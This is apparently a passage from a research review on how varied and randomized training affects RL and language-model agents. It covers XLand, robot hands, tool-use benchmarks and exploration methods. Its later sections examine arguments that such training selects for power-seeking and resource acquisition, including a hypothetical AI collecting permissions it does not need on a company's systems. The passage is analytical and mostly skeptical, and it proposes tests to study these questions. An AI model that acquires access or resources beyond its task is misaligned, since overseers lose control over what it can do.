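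The kind of variety in the training worlds mattered too. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0% and the best possible play gets 100%. A network trained on worlds from an older random generator scored 87–99% on that generator's worlds, but only 32–48% on Wang and colleagues' worlds, where random moves rarely reach the most rewarding states. A network trained on Wang and colleagues' worlds scored 80–95% on both kinds.

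These networks learned by imitating the best action in each task, as calculated by a program that knew the task completely. The program never needed to gather information, so the networks had no experiments to copy. The results therefore show how fast a network learns from experience, but provide little evidence about whether it will seek out useful experience.

AdA and the networks of Wang and colleagues adapt through memory while their weights stay fixed. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* that variety can also slow learning in an agent whose weights keep changing. Their agents combine objects on a grid to make a goal object, and a wrong combination can end the episode with a penalty. The rules for combining objects never change, so the agents can learn them permanently. The agents trained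 on ten sets of tasks in sequence, each with either a few or many layouts and recipe structures.

Agents trained with 256 layouts and 256 structures per set succeeded in about 77% of episodes at the end of the first set, compared with 69% for agents that had 16 of each. By the tenth set the order had reversed, with 81% for the agents with more variety and 94% for those with less. Larger networks, transformers and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove the plateau. The agents with the most variety kept improving at the first set without further practice on it, and reached about 93%. Seth and colleagues suggest that the network kept refining what all the sets had in common, which hindered it from learning what was specific to the newest one. They saw a similar pattern in a physics game, so it isn't limited to recipes.

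AdA was always given its goal, even when the rules were hidden. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained an agent that also had to discover its goal, using a simplified grid version of XLand with hidden rules and dead ends. A second policy searched for goals that were still hard for the agent after several trials, and the agent trained on those of intermediate difficulty. The trained agent explored and adapted better on new goals, rules and maps than agents trained from scratch or with an older method of practising without external rewards.

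Agents still struggle with new kinds of task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an agent on Meta-World, a collection of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent became almost perfect when only the hidden parameters of a single skill varied, but after training on 45 of the tasks, it failed to generalize to the other five, much as AdA failed when it needed a tool. *METTA* (2026), which gives agents a longer memory, reports results for new versions of familiar tasks separately from results for new kinds of task. A single average over "unseen tasks" would hide this distinction. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models to use several attempts at games such as Minesweeper, then tests them on other games such as Mastermind.

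## Does varied training have the same effects on language-model agents?

Most of the robot policies and game-playing agents described so far began training with random weights. A language-model agent starts from a large language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. It acts by writing *tool calls*, short structured requests that make a program look up a bank balance, book a meeting or run some code, and it reads the results as text. Developers train it further with reinforcement learning, and several groups now randomize that training much as roboticists do.

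### Typos, broken services and changing tasks

For language-model agents, a typo in the user's request corresponds to sensor noise, a service that times out to a motor that responds late, and irrelevant tools with similar names to clutter on the table. Changing the game, the website or the goal between episodes is task randomization. The agent can see a typo, but it can't tell that a service is down until it makes a call, so the state of the service is a hidden parameter.

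The designer still has to choose the training distribution. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) collected 177,700 tool results from nine public benchmarks, 24,510 of them errors, and sorted the errors into eight families. Its training program injects errors at random but balances the families, so that the agent encounters the rare ones often enough to learn how to recover.

If tools fail too often during training, an agent can get too little reward to learn from, just as a robot hand can when its simulated physics varies too widely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters handled failures in up to 5% of its tool calls during training, but did noticeably worse at high failure rates.

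The main difference from robotics is that a language model starts out trained on plenty of text in which people retry failed requests or rule out answers in guessing games, so it may do both before any randomized training. Researchers can credit the randomization for such behavior only if they compare the trained model with the same model before training and with a copy that had the same training without the variation.

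### Training on perturbed tool calls

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, provide the numbers for both comparisons. Their benchmark starts with 199 short tasks from five older collections, in which the agent has to call the right tool with the right arguments. The team altered these tasks in 22 ways, each based on a bug report or a published finding, to make 3,522 perturbed versions. The alterations fall into four groups:

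- **Noisy wording:** typos in the request, or paraphrases of the request or of the tools' descriptions.
- **Distracting tools:** an extra tool with the same name as the right one, or several similar tools.
- **Misleading labels:** names and descriptions that give a false impression of which tool is cheaper or faster.
- **Failing tools:** the first call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the agent gets one more turn.

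In earlier work, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was trained by reinforcement learning on 4,000 clean examples, using a recipe called ToolRL. Zhou and colleagues kept the recipe's code and settings but replaced the examples with perturbed ones, drawn evenly from 16 of the 22 types. They left out failing tools to test whether robustness would carry over to a problem absent from training. In a second version, they kept about half of the examples clean. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model got right.

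| Test tasks | Before this training | Clean training | Perturbed training | Half-perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| Noisy wording | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 60.9 |
| Distracting tools | 41.3 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Misleading labels | 16.2 | 18.8 | 31.2 | 29.5 |
| Failing tools | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 42.6 |
| All perturbed tasks | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 46.1 |

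Perturbed training raised accuracy on the perturbed tasks by about six points compared with clean training, nearly matching the 47.0% scored by a specialized 14-billion-parameter model. It caused no measurable loss on clean tasks, but there were only 199 of those, so each score is uncertain by about 6.5 points and a small loss is possible. The team also trained each version only once. I would classify the improvement as robustness rather than hedging, since no loss appeared under normal conditions.

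Apart from tasks with failing tools, nearly all the improvement came on tasks with misleading labels. In some of these, the user asks for a cheap option, and one tool's name suggests a low cost but its description lists a higher one. Accuracy on tasks with misleading labels was 19.6% after clean training and 46.1% after perturbed training.

To test whether the robustness extended to perturbations absent from training, the team trained two more models on equal amounts of perturbed data, one with misleading labels and one without. When tested with misleading labels, the first scored 30.3% and the second 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after clean training. Some robustness therefore carries over to a new kind of perturbation, but most of the gain comes from training on that kind.

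The scoring of two of the six misleading-label types is questionable. In a published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil and the agent calls a tool named "country_info.capital", but the benchmark accepts only a newly added tool named "cou_info.cap". The user doesn't mention cost or speed, so it isn't obvious that the agent made a mistake. No model scored above 22% on either type.

### Did training create persistence or protect it?

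Zhou and colleagues were most surprised by the result on failing tools, which were not part of the perturbed training. Out of 1,194 trials, the model with clean training failed 808 and the model with perturbed training failed 702. The first model gave up without making another call in 380 trials, compared with about 240 for the second, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The team concludes that perturbed training made the model more persistent, even with errors that were not in its training.

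This looks less impressive given the model's scores before training. The next table shows the percentage of trials in which each model recovered from each kind of error.

| Error after the first call | Before this training | Clean training | Perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Too many requests | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Invalid credentials | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
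| Server error | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Unreadable response | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Response in the wrong format | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |

On average, the model with perturbed training scored 8.9 points higher than the model with clean training. Clean training had lowered the starting model's score by 4.8 points, so more than half of that advantage came from avoiding this loss. With timeouts and refused requests, the model with perturbed training did about as well as the starting model. It did 5 to 10 points better on the last three kinds of error, so perturbed training may have strengthened some habits as well as protecting others. However, its clean accuracy had also risen. Failing tools lowered both models' scores by nearly the same amount from their clean scores, 23.7 points for the starting model and 23.1 for the model with perturbed training.

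Clean training can do much more damage than this. Another version of the model, trained by imitating clean examples instead of by reinforcement learning, recovered from only about 2% of errors. If Zhou and colleagues had compared perturbed training only with that version, randomization would have seemed to create an ability that the model already had.

A similar problem affects training on whole environments. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four text environments (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household or a science laboratory) and tested it in the others. In preliminary experiments, scores rose in the training environment but fell in unfamiliar ones. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent read consistently improved its performance in the other environments. This is also a form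 of robustness, but the researchers describe their aim as preventing the decline, and some of the improvement may be a smaller drop in scores rather than a gain.

They also found that training the model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning protected its performance in the environments the demonstrations covered, but its performance in other environments dropped significantly. The same randomized training could therefore affect two models differently if their earlier training differed.

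Persistence also isn't always good. AgentRobustBench gives full marks for repeating the right call after an invalid-credentials message and none for telling the user about the problem, so its scores can't distinguish sensible persistence from stubbornness. When a timeout could recur up to three times, the recovery rate of the model with clean training fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues don't report that test for the model with perturbed training.

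*Bench2Robust* (2026) controls whether a task is still solvable after a tool fails and treats stopping as a possible response, so it is better suited to teaching an agent when to give up. In *PALADIN* (2025), GPT-5 adds suitable recoveries to records of failed tool use, and the agent learns from the corrected records. Persistence learned this way comes partly from GPT-5's examples, so it is weak evidence about what randomization selects for.

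### Learning to ask useful questions

The tasks in AgentRobustBench give an agent little reason to gather information. For *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues designed ten groups of text tasks that require it, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, usually made 20 attempts at each training task, with settings that encouraged variety. They trained it to imitate its best successful attempts, and then to prefer them to failures or much slower successes. This method, called PAPRIKA, isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because it learns from a fixed collection of attempts instead of generating new ones as the policy improves.

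Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value. The model showed no noticeable loss on six standard tests of general ability.

The researchers then left one group at a time out of training to see whether the skill would transfer to it. The clearest result came from the bandit task, in which the agent had 20 pulls to work out which slot machine paid best. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. The agent also improved on several other groups when they were left out, but barely improved on Mastermind. The bandit test set contained only one task, so the 20-point gain may not apply to other bandits.

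These pulls are experiments in the strict sense, because the score depended only on the final choice and a pull had no value apart from the information it gave. The result is therefore better evidence of experimentation than AdA's attempts to find the right object, which could earn reward directly. But a higher success rate could mean either that the agent chose more informative pulls or that it drew better conclusions from the same ones. Tajwar and colleagues found that training also reduced the number of turns the agent needed on their tasks, but this doesn't separate the two explanations either. Separating them would require scoring each pull or question by its expected information gain, as in the ZendoWorld study.

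The starting model matters here too, because training could only reinforce strategies that already appeared in the model's own attempts. Tajwar and colleagues expect worse results from a weaker starting model. Varied training seems to have made the model use these strategies more reliably and on new tasks, but it probably didn't create them.

### Several attempts at the same task

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a method they call LaMer to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to make up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it can read its earlier attempts and reflections during the next attempt. The researchers compared LaMer with standard reinforcement learning on independent attempts, using the same total number of attempts for each training update.

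The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts. The standard agent is the best of the four agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Task | Agent | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Standard | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Standard | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
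| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | Standard | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Before training, the model solved at most 13% of any of these tasks in three attempts. LaMer also did better on two kinds of household chore absent from training. It succeeded in 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for standard reinforcement learning and 42.8% for the untrained model. For moving two objects, the figures were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%.

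LaMer's improvement between attempts is implicit adaptation. It's less clear that the agent experiments in the strict sense. On Minesweeper and WebShop it did worse than the standard agent at the first attempt, as expected if it gave up some immediate success for information. This trade could be worthwhile, because training counted a success on the second attempt as 0.6 of a success on the first, and one on the third as 0.36. Ignoring delays within an attempt, LaMer scores 0.60 on Minesweeper by this measure and the standard agent scores 0.54.

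But LaMer also had less practice at first attempts. For each task in an update, the standard agent made 24 independent attempts, while LaMer made 8 first attempts and used the rest of its budget on later ones. Its lower score on first attempts could therefore be due to incomplete learning. One could check this by telling the trained agent that it has only one attempt and seeing whether it plays differently.

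The Sokoban results are a further reason for caution. The agent can see the whole board, so it has no hidden parameter to discover, yet two further attempts raised its success rate by 13.5 points. At least on this task, it must be improving by correcting its plans. The written reflections helped a lot. LaMer solved 56.4% of the puzzles in three attempts when it had only the reflections, compared with 34.8% when it had only its earlier moves.

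Jiang and colleagues also measured how much an agent's attempts at the same task varied. The untrained model's attempts varied most, the standard agent's least, and LaMer's fell in between. This suggests that LaMer's training preserves some of the variety that standard training removes, although the paper's title says that it *induces* exploration. The untrained model rarely succeeded, so variety alone isn't enough for useful exploration.

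*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* presents ORBIT, a training method that gives the agent three attempts at each game and a reward for every success. After training on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, a model with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on two games it hadn't trained on, Mastermind and maze navigation. ORBIT also clearly outperformed standard reinforcement learning.

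In the maze, the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so a failed attempt reveals part of the map. Using that map on the next attempt is implicit adaptation. Showing experimentation in the strict sense would require evidence that the agent explores even when doing so lowers its chance of reaching the exit on that attempt. The paper also gives the language model's existing knowledge as a reason for not training from scratch, so the transfer between games may depend on pretraining as well as on varied training.

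### Access and resources beyond the task

None of these studies measures whether an agent acquires access or resources that its task doesn't need. They count correct tool calls, purchases and solved puzzles, and most of the tasks offer nothing extra to acquire. Tajwar and colleagues come closest, but their training favours the quickest success, and they use "curiosity" to mean gathering "only the information required to solve a given task". To test whether agents acquire more than a task requires, researchers could offer them an optional permission that is useless for the current task but would help with many others. They would then need to compare how often three models accept it: the starting model, one with unvaried training and one with varied training.

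## Do these results show selection for means useful to most goals?

Some writers on AI risk would expect varied training to make an agent accept a permission it doesn't need. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers what an imagined future AI system might want after training on video games, coding problems, computer tasks and records of AI research. One of several hypotheses is that it would want things that had been useful throughout its training, such as knowledge, power and resources. Kokotajlo is extremely uncertain about this.

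According to the hypothesis, training on widely varying tasks rewards behavior that helps with many of them, because a trick that suits only one task adds little reward overall. Information, tools, resources and open options help with most tasks, so varied training should leave an agent with a tendency to acquire them.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists tools and resources among the things that would help with many possible goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes OpenAI agents that learned to build shelters from loose objects while playing hide and seek. It concludes that reinforcement learning has already produced "instrumental goals including tool-use", where an instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of another goal. Because the hiding agents needed shelter, this example shows that agents can learn to use objects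 for the goal they have, but not that they collect objects they have no use for.

### Abilities that carry over between tasks

There is good evidence that varied training favors abilities that are useful across many tasks. Stooke and colleagues trained the final XLand agent for another 100 million steps, or about half an hour, on each of several hand-written tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900 points theoretically available. Networks trained from random weights for the same time averaged 9% and scored nothing on most of the tasks. The XLand agent must have already had abilities that many games require, such as finding its way around and handling objects. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) notes a parallel in computer vision, where networks reliably learn to detect edges, which suggests that edge detection is useful for many tasks.

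However, once an ability is stored in a network's weights, the agent can use it in every later episode without acquiring it again, whereas it must spend time or effort to get a tool or a good position in each new world. Evidence that training selects for general abilities is therefore not yet evidence that it selects for acquiring things.

### Are some means useful for most goals?

Information is the clearest example of a means useful to most goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't received it. Money, energy and computing power also make an agent more effective, whatever its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proves that in many environments the best policies for randomly chosen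 goals tend to move towards states that give the agent more power. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, later work extended this result to some suboptimal policies.

Outside the theory, gathering information usually takes time or other resources. The gripper in the earlier example did best to skip its test when slippery objects were rare enough. Having more options can also make no difference. For one formal definition of power, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves a weak form of convergence between goals and shows that two stronger forms fail.

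A common objection is that we can infer little about the goals an AI system will actually have from facts about most possible goals. In the discussion under *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one participant argues that building something "intrinsically picks out a small section of the space of possibilities". Another replies with the example of a loaded die, whose faces aren't equally likely. Someone who doesn't know how the die is loaded can still learn something from how many faces are bad.

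The objection is weaker than usual for XLand, because a program did draw goals at random from an enormous range. If some object or position had been useful for most of those goals, the agent would have had reason to seek it in most games. But the agent could see which goal it had, so it could also have learned when that object or position wasn't useful.

Agents may not pursue something even if it is useful for nearly every goal. The essay *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* takes this distinction from Dmitri Gallow, who separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will seek it. Whether a trained agent seeks what is useful for most goals depends on what training rewarded, and that depends partly on when the agent learned its goal.

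### A tool that half of all tasks need

Suppose that a tool costs 1 point to fetch. It is worth 4 points in half of all tasks and nothing in the others.

| Plan | Average gain | Possible if the goal comes too late for fetching? |
|---|---|---|
| Never fetch the tool | 0 | Yes |
| Always fetch it | 1 | Yes |
| Fetch it only when the goal requires it | 1.5 | No |

An agent that sees its goal first should fetch the tool only when it needs it. If the goal appears after the last chance to fetch, the agent's best plan is to always fetch the tool, even though it can't use it half the time.

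Cassie, a two-legged robot trained on random stairs, shows the same pattern in practice. Its policy kept taking inefficient high steps on flat ground only when it had no information that they were unnecessary.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of different tasks. Two would be enough, one that needs the tool and one that doesn't. More variety might help the agent apply what it has learned to unfamiliar tasks, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to fetch a tool it can see is useless.

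Letting the agent keep the tool isn't enough to change the result either. With three tasks in a row, fetching the tool at the start gains 5 points on average. Waiting until a task needs it gains about 5.1, because one time in eight none of the tasks needs it. Fetching early gains more only if waiting has a drawback, such as a larger penalty for fetching later. If the penalty doubles after the first task, fetching at the start still gains 5 points, but waiting gains only 4.75.

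A further question is how strongly training discourages an agent from fetching tools it doesn't need. Suppose that the tool costs c and is worth fetching in a fraction q of tasks. An agent that can see its goal but always fetches anyway loses, on average,

$$c\,(1-q)$$

compared with an agent that fetches only when necessary. In the example this is 0.5 points per task, which training should easily correct. But for a tool that costs 0.1 and helps in 95% of tasks, the loss is only 0.005 points. Training would then do very little to teach the agent the exceptions. The selection argument is therefore most plausible for things that cost almost nothing and help with almost everything.

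### What did XLand reward?

XLand offered little reward for stockpiling. The agent saw its goal at every step. Each episode began with an empty memory and a freshly arranged world, so the agent couldn't keep objects or knowledge for later games.

The early goal-reversal reward is no exception, because training did not count anything that happened after each reversal. An agent could have prepared for the next reversal by leaving an object where it would be easy to move back, but it would have received no reward for doing so.

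Keeping options open could still help within an episode, because many goals allowed more than one solution and another player might take an object the agent needed. In one film, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere, among other ways. It first headed for the floor, but after about 2.5 seconds it saw the sphere and took the pyramid there instead. Since the agent already needed the pyramid for one solution, the film doesn't show whether the pyramid's usefulness for both influenced what the agent did.

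The later agent AdA had more reason to accumulate information, because its memory lasted for several trials of the same task. It had no such reason to accumulate objects, which the program put back after each trial.

### Did the robot hand prepare for its next goal?

OpenAI's robot hand is closer to the case in which the goal arrives late, because it received each new goal only after reaching the last one. Akkaya and colleagues also discounted reward by only 0.2% per step, so a reward 4 seconds away, about the time a simulated flip took, kept about 90% of its value. Finishing each flip with the cube in a position that suited whatever goal came next would therefore have increased the hand's total reward.

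Holding on to the cube was the most general-purpose means, because dropping it ended the episode and any chance of reaching later goals. At 4 seconds per goal, an early drop would lose bonuses worth about 47 points, more than twice the 20-point penalty for the drop itself. An agent can therefore have a strong incentive to stay able to act, even when each goal is trivial. But the explicit penalty makes it impossible to tell how much of the hand's tendency to hold on came from the value of future goals. The hand also straightened the cube's faces, which makes any later rotation easier, but the flip goals required this directly.

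None of the hand experiments described so far measured preparation directly. The nearest evidence is a side result of the memory-wipe test, in which the cube was already in what Akkaya and colleagues call a "more beneficial position" when the memory was wiped. The policy may have learned to leave the cube there to help with the next goal, or any successful flip may happen to end with the cube in a convenient place.

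To test whether training on a series of goals teaches a policy to prepare for the next one, researchers could train one policy on episodes with 50 goals and another on episodes that end after a single goal. Each policy would flip the cube once, and a third policy would then take over and flip it again. If the training does teach preparation, the third policy should be faster when it takes over from the policy trained on 50 goals.

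### Trapped in a chasm

Two of XLand's hand-written tasks put a gap in the floor between the agent and the object it had to reach. The agent earned some reward when the gap was small but none when it was wider. Stooke and colleagues report that in failed gap tasks the agent fell in and couldn't get out. After that, it could no longer build the ramp it needed to cross.

The agent could escape from anywhere in its training worlds. The result is therefore good evidence that training on a wide variety of goals did not, by itself, produce a general rule of avoiding irreversible moves, but it doesn't show that agents would fail to learn such a rule in worlds with traps. According to the selection argument, agents learn to keep their options open where doing so increases reward, and in XLand an agent that fell off a ledge could always walk back up.

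Another weakness of the test is that all the reward was on the far side, so an agent that couldn't build the ramp would have scored zero whether it fell in or stayed on the edge. A better test would add a second object on the near side that becomes rewarding after a minute. An agent that fell in would then lose the chance to get that reward, and researchers could compare agents trained with and without traps.

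### Changing the goal partway through

Stooke and colleagues also tested what happened when the agent's goal changed during an episode, which never occurred in training. They chose 500 simple tasks, each with a single relation to satisfy, and kept the other players inactive. The agent pursued one goal for a minute, then had two minutes to meet a different one. In comparison runs, the researchers wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed, so it approached the new goal as if the episode had just begun.

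The scores were almost identical, so the agent could evidently drop its old goal and pursue a new one, which is useful for any agent with varied tasks. This ability may come partly from the design of its network, because the part that holds its memory doesn't receive the goal, which enters later. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this is arguably why the agent could switch so easily.

The comparison also provides some evidence about knowledge as a means useful to most goals. After a minute in a world, an agent that had learned its layout should have had an advantage over a copy with an empty memory, but no advantage appeared. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal one, because saving a few seconds out of two minutes barely changes the score. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the agent stored information for goals it didn't yet have.

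The network's internal activity supports the same conclusion. It reflected whether the goal currently held, but Stooke and colleagues found no comparable sign of whether the agent's predictions were correct about every relation in the goal, including those that mattered only for solutions the agent wasn't pursuing. They conclude that the agent attends mainly to what is relevant to its current solution. This test is indirect because the network could hold information in a form that their method didn't detect.

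One reported habit may be evidence of selection for means useful to most goals. The same researchers describe the agent seeking out another player to gather information about it "irrespective of its goal". If "its" refers to the agent, the agent gathered information even when its own goal didn't call for it. If "its" refers to the other player, the behaviour could just be a sensible way to deal with a player whose goal is hidden. The researchers don't report how often it happened or whether it reduced the agent's reward.

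### Avoiding conflict

Staying out of other players' way might also help with most goals. To test whether agents learned this, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the final agent at intervals of 10 billion training steps and had them play one another. In one game, an agent could earn reward by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other player wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. The spheres were equally far away, so the only apparent reason to choose the purple one was to avoid a contest.

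Copies of the agent with more training chose the purple sphere more often, although this didn't necessarily raise their scores on average. Early copies mostly ignored the conflict and earned less and less as their opponents improved. The researchers attribute the change to the games the agent played in training, since these copies had never trained against one another.

If this interpretation is right, the agent learned to avoid conflict in other games and kept doing so in a game where it gained little by it. However, the agent had no direct information about what the other player wanted, and every episode took place in the same world with the yellow sphere as the contested one. A growing preference for purple, or for one side of the room, would therefore produce the same trend. Swapping the spheres' colours and positions would be a simple way to check for this. The 13 copies also came from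 a single training run.

In another game, the final agent did the opposite. The game resembled rock, paper, scissors, with three coloured spheres in place of the hand signs. The other player always went for the yellow sphere, so the agent could have earned reward by holding the purple one, which beats it. Instead, the agent took the yellow sphere from the other player and held on to it while the other player tried to get it back. So the agent hadn't learned a general rule of leaving contested objects alone.

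### Playing Chicken

The same 13 copies played a version of *Chicken*, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. The table shows the payoffs the researchers assigned, with the agent's first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent dominates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

As training went on, agents cooperated more when playing against themselves. They dominated more often when playing against copies from early in training. On a quick reading, this might suggest that capable agents learn to dominate weaker ones.

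The details of the game suggest a less dramatic explanation. To "dominate", a player had to see a yellow pyramid while the other player didn't. To "cooperate", it needed the other player to see the pyramid. Each choice also required certain objects to be in sight of each other. A payoff of 2 meant that there were two ways to earn a point, not that the reward was doubled, because XLand never gives more than 1 point per step. Domination also didn't harm a player who cooperated, since that player's payoff was 1 either way.

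A poorly trained player that wanders without looking at the pyramid makes cooperation difficult and domination easy. Stooke and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that cooperation requires both players to be capable of it. The result shows that agents adapted their behaviour to their partner. It gives no reason to think that they valued dominance, since they dominated less when cooperation was available.

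### Skill, habit or drive?

These results are easier to interpret if we separate three things that the phrase "a tendency to acquire" can mean:

- A **skill** is the ability to get or use something when the current goal calls for it. An agent that only has the skill leaves the thing alone when it isn't useful.
- A **habit** is behaviour triggered by a familiar context, such as a particular object or an unmet goal, even if it doesn't pay on that occasion. It stops when the trigger is absent.
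- A **drive** persists across contexts. The agent accepts costs and finds new routes to get the thing, even where having it doesn't pay.

None of the experiments shows a drive to acquire tools, resources or influence. Building a shelter or a ramp is a skill, as is switching to a new goal. On the available evidence, choosing between cooperation and domination is also a skill. Throwing objects around when the goal is unmet and choosing the uncontested sphere could be habits.

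*AGI safety from first principles* makes a related distinction between AI systems that pursue power for the sake of other goals, pursue it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming at it. An agent with only the skill belongs to the first group when it uses the skill to serve its goal, and it can still be dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that an agent fetching coffee needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee, while one with a much broader goal has reason to secure its survival and resources for much longer. Such an agent could acquire a great deal because its goal required it, even with no drive to acquire things for their own sake. XLand's goals lasted two minutes, so its agents provide hardly any evidence about this.

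### How strong is the selection argument?

The best way to defend the argument is to accept all these results but point out that richer training could be very different. XLand's agents didn't stockpile objects or avoid traps, but nothing in their training rewarded them for doing so, so there was no selection to observe. Suppose an AI system works for weeks on a company's computers, keeping its files and permissions from one task to the next, and new instructions can arrive at any time. If a permission takes days to obtain, the system does better by asking before the need arises. Extra permissions may also have almost no drawback for the system and help with most of its work. By the earlier calculation, training would then barely discourage it from collecting too many, even when it could see that its current task didn't need them.

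The best reply is that a small penalty for excess isn't a reward for it. When an agent can see its goal and loses nothing by waiting, acquiring only what it needs always does at least as well as acquiring everything. Designers can also increase the penalty by deducting reward for unused permissions. Kokotajlo also objects that the goals developers intend would have led to high reward during training too, so it isn't clear why an agent should end up wanting resources instead. The theorems about power don't settle the matter. One participant in the discussion under *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* finds some support in them but concedes that they concern optimal agents, which may look quite unlike trained ones. Later extensions narrow that gap but don't show what any particular training run will produce.

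On balance, the experiments and the tool example support a conditional version of the argument, which is that training favours acquiring something in advance when the agent can't yet tell whether it will be needed and getting it later would be harder. They don't show whether a policy trained this way would keep acquiring things after those conditions had disappeared, but an experiment could test this.

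### Separating the three

Such an experiment could use the tool from the earlier example. Researchers would train agents to fetch it despite a small penalty, then test them in situations where a skill, a habit and a drive lead to different behaviour. In every test, the agent would see its goal before deciding.

| Test | Skill | Habit | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs the tool | Fetches it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
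| The task doesn't need the tool, but the setting is familiar | Leaves it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| The task doesn't need the tool, and the agent must reach it by an unfamiliar route | Leaves it | Leaves it | Fetches it |

The researchers would first have to check that the agent understands its goal and can follow the unfamiliar route when the task does need the tool. Otherwise an agent might fetch a useless tool out of confusion, or leave it because it couldn't find the way. They should also gradually increase the reward the agent loses by fetching the tool, because a drive to fetch it matters more if it persists despite a large loss.

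An agent could pass such tests in one setting and still have a drive in another. Kokotajlo considers "if-else" goals, which an AI system pursues only when some condition holds. An agent might ignore spare tools in a short game but collect spare permissions during a long project, so the tests would have to include settings like those where people plan to use it.

To find out what causes the behaviour, the researchers would need to vary the training as well. Some agents would see their goals before they could fetch the tool, and others only afterwards. Within each group, some would train on a handful of tasks and others on thousands. The reward lost by fetching the tool and the share of tasks that need it would stay the same. If agents fetched useless tools mainly after training with late goals, the timing of the goals would be the cause. If agents that had always seen their goals in advance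 fetched useless tools more often after training on thousands of tasks than on a few, that would be evidence that variety creates the tendency.
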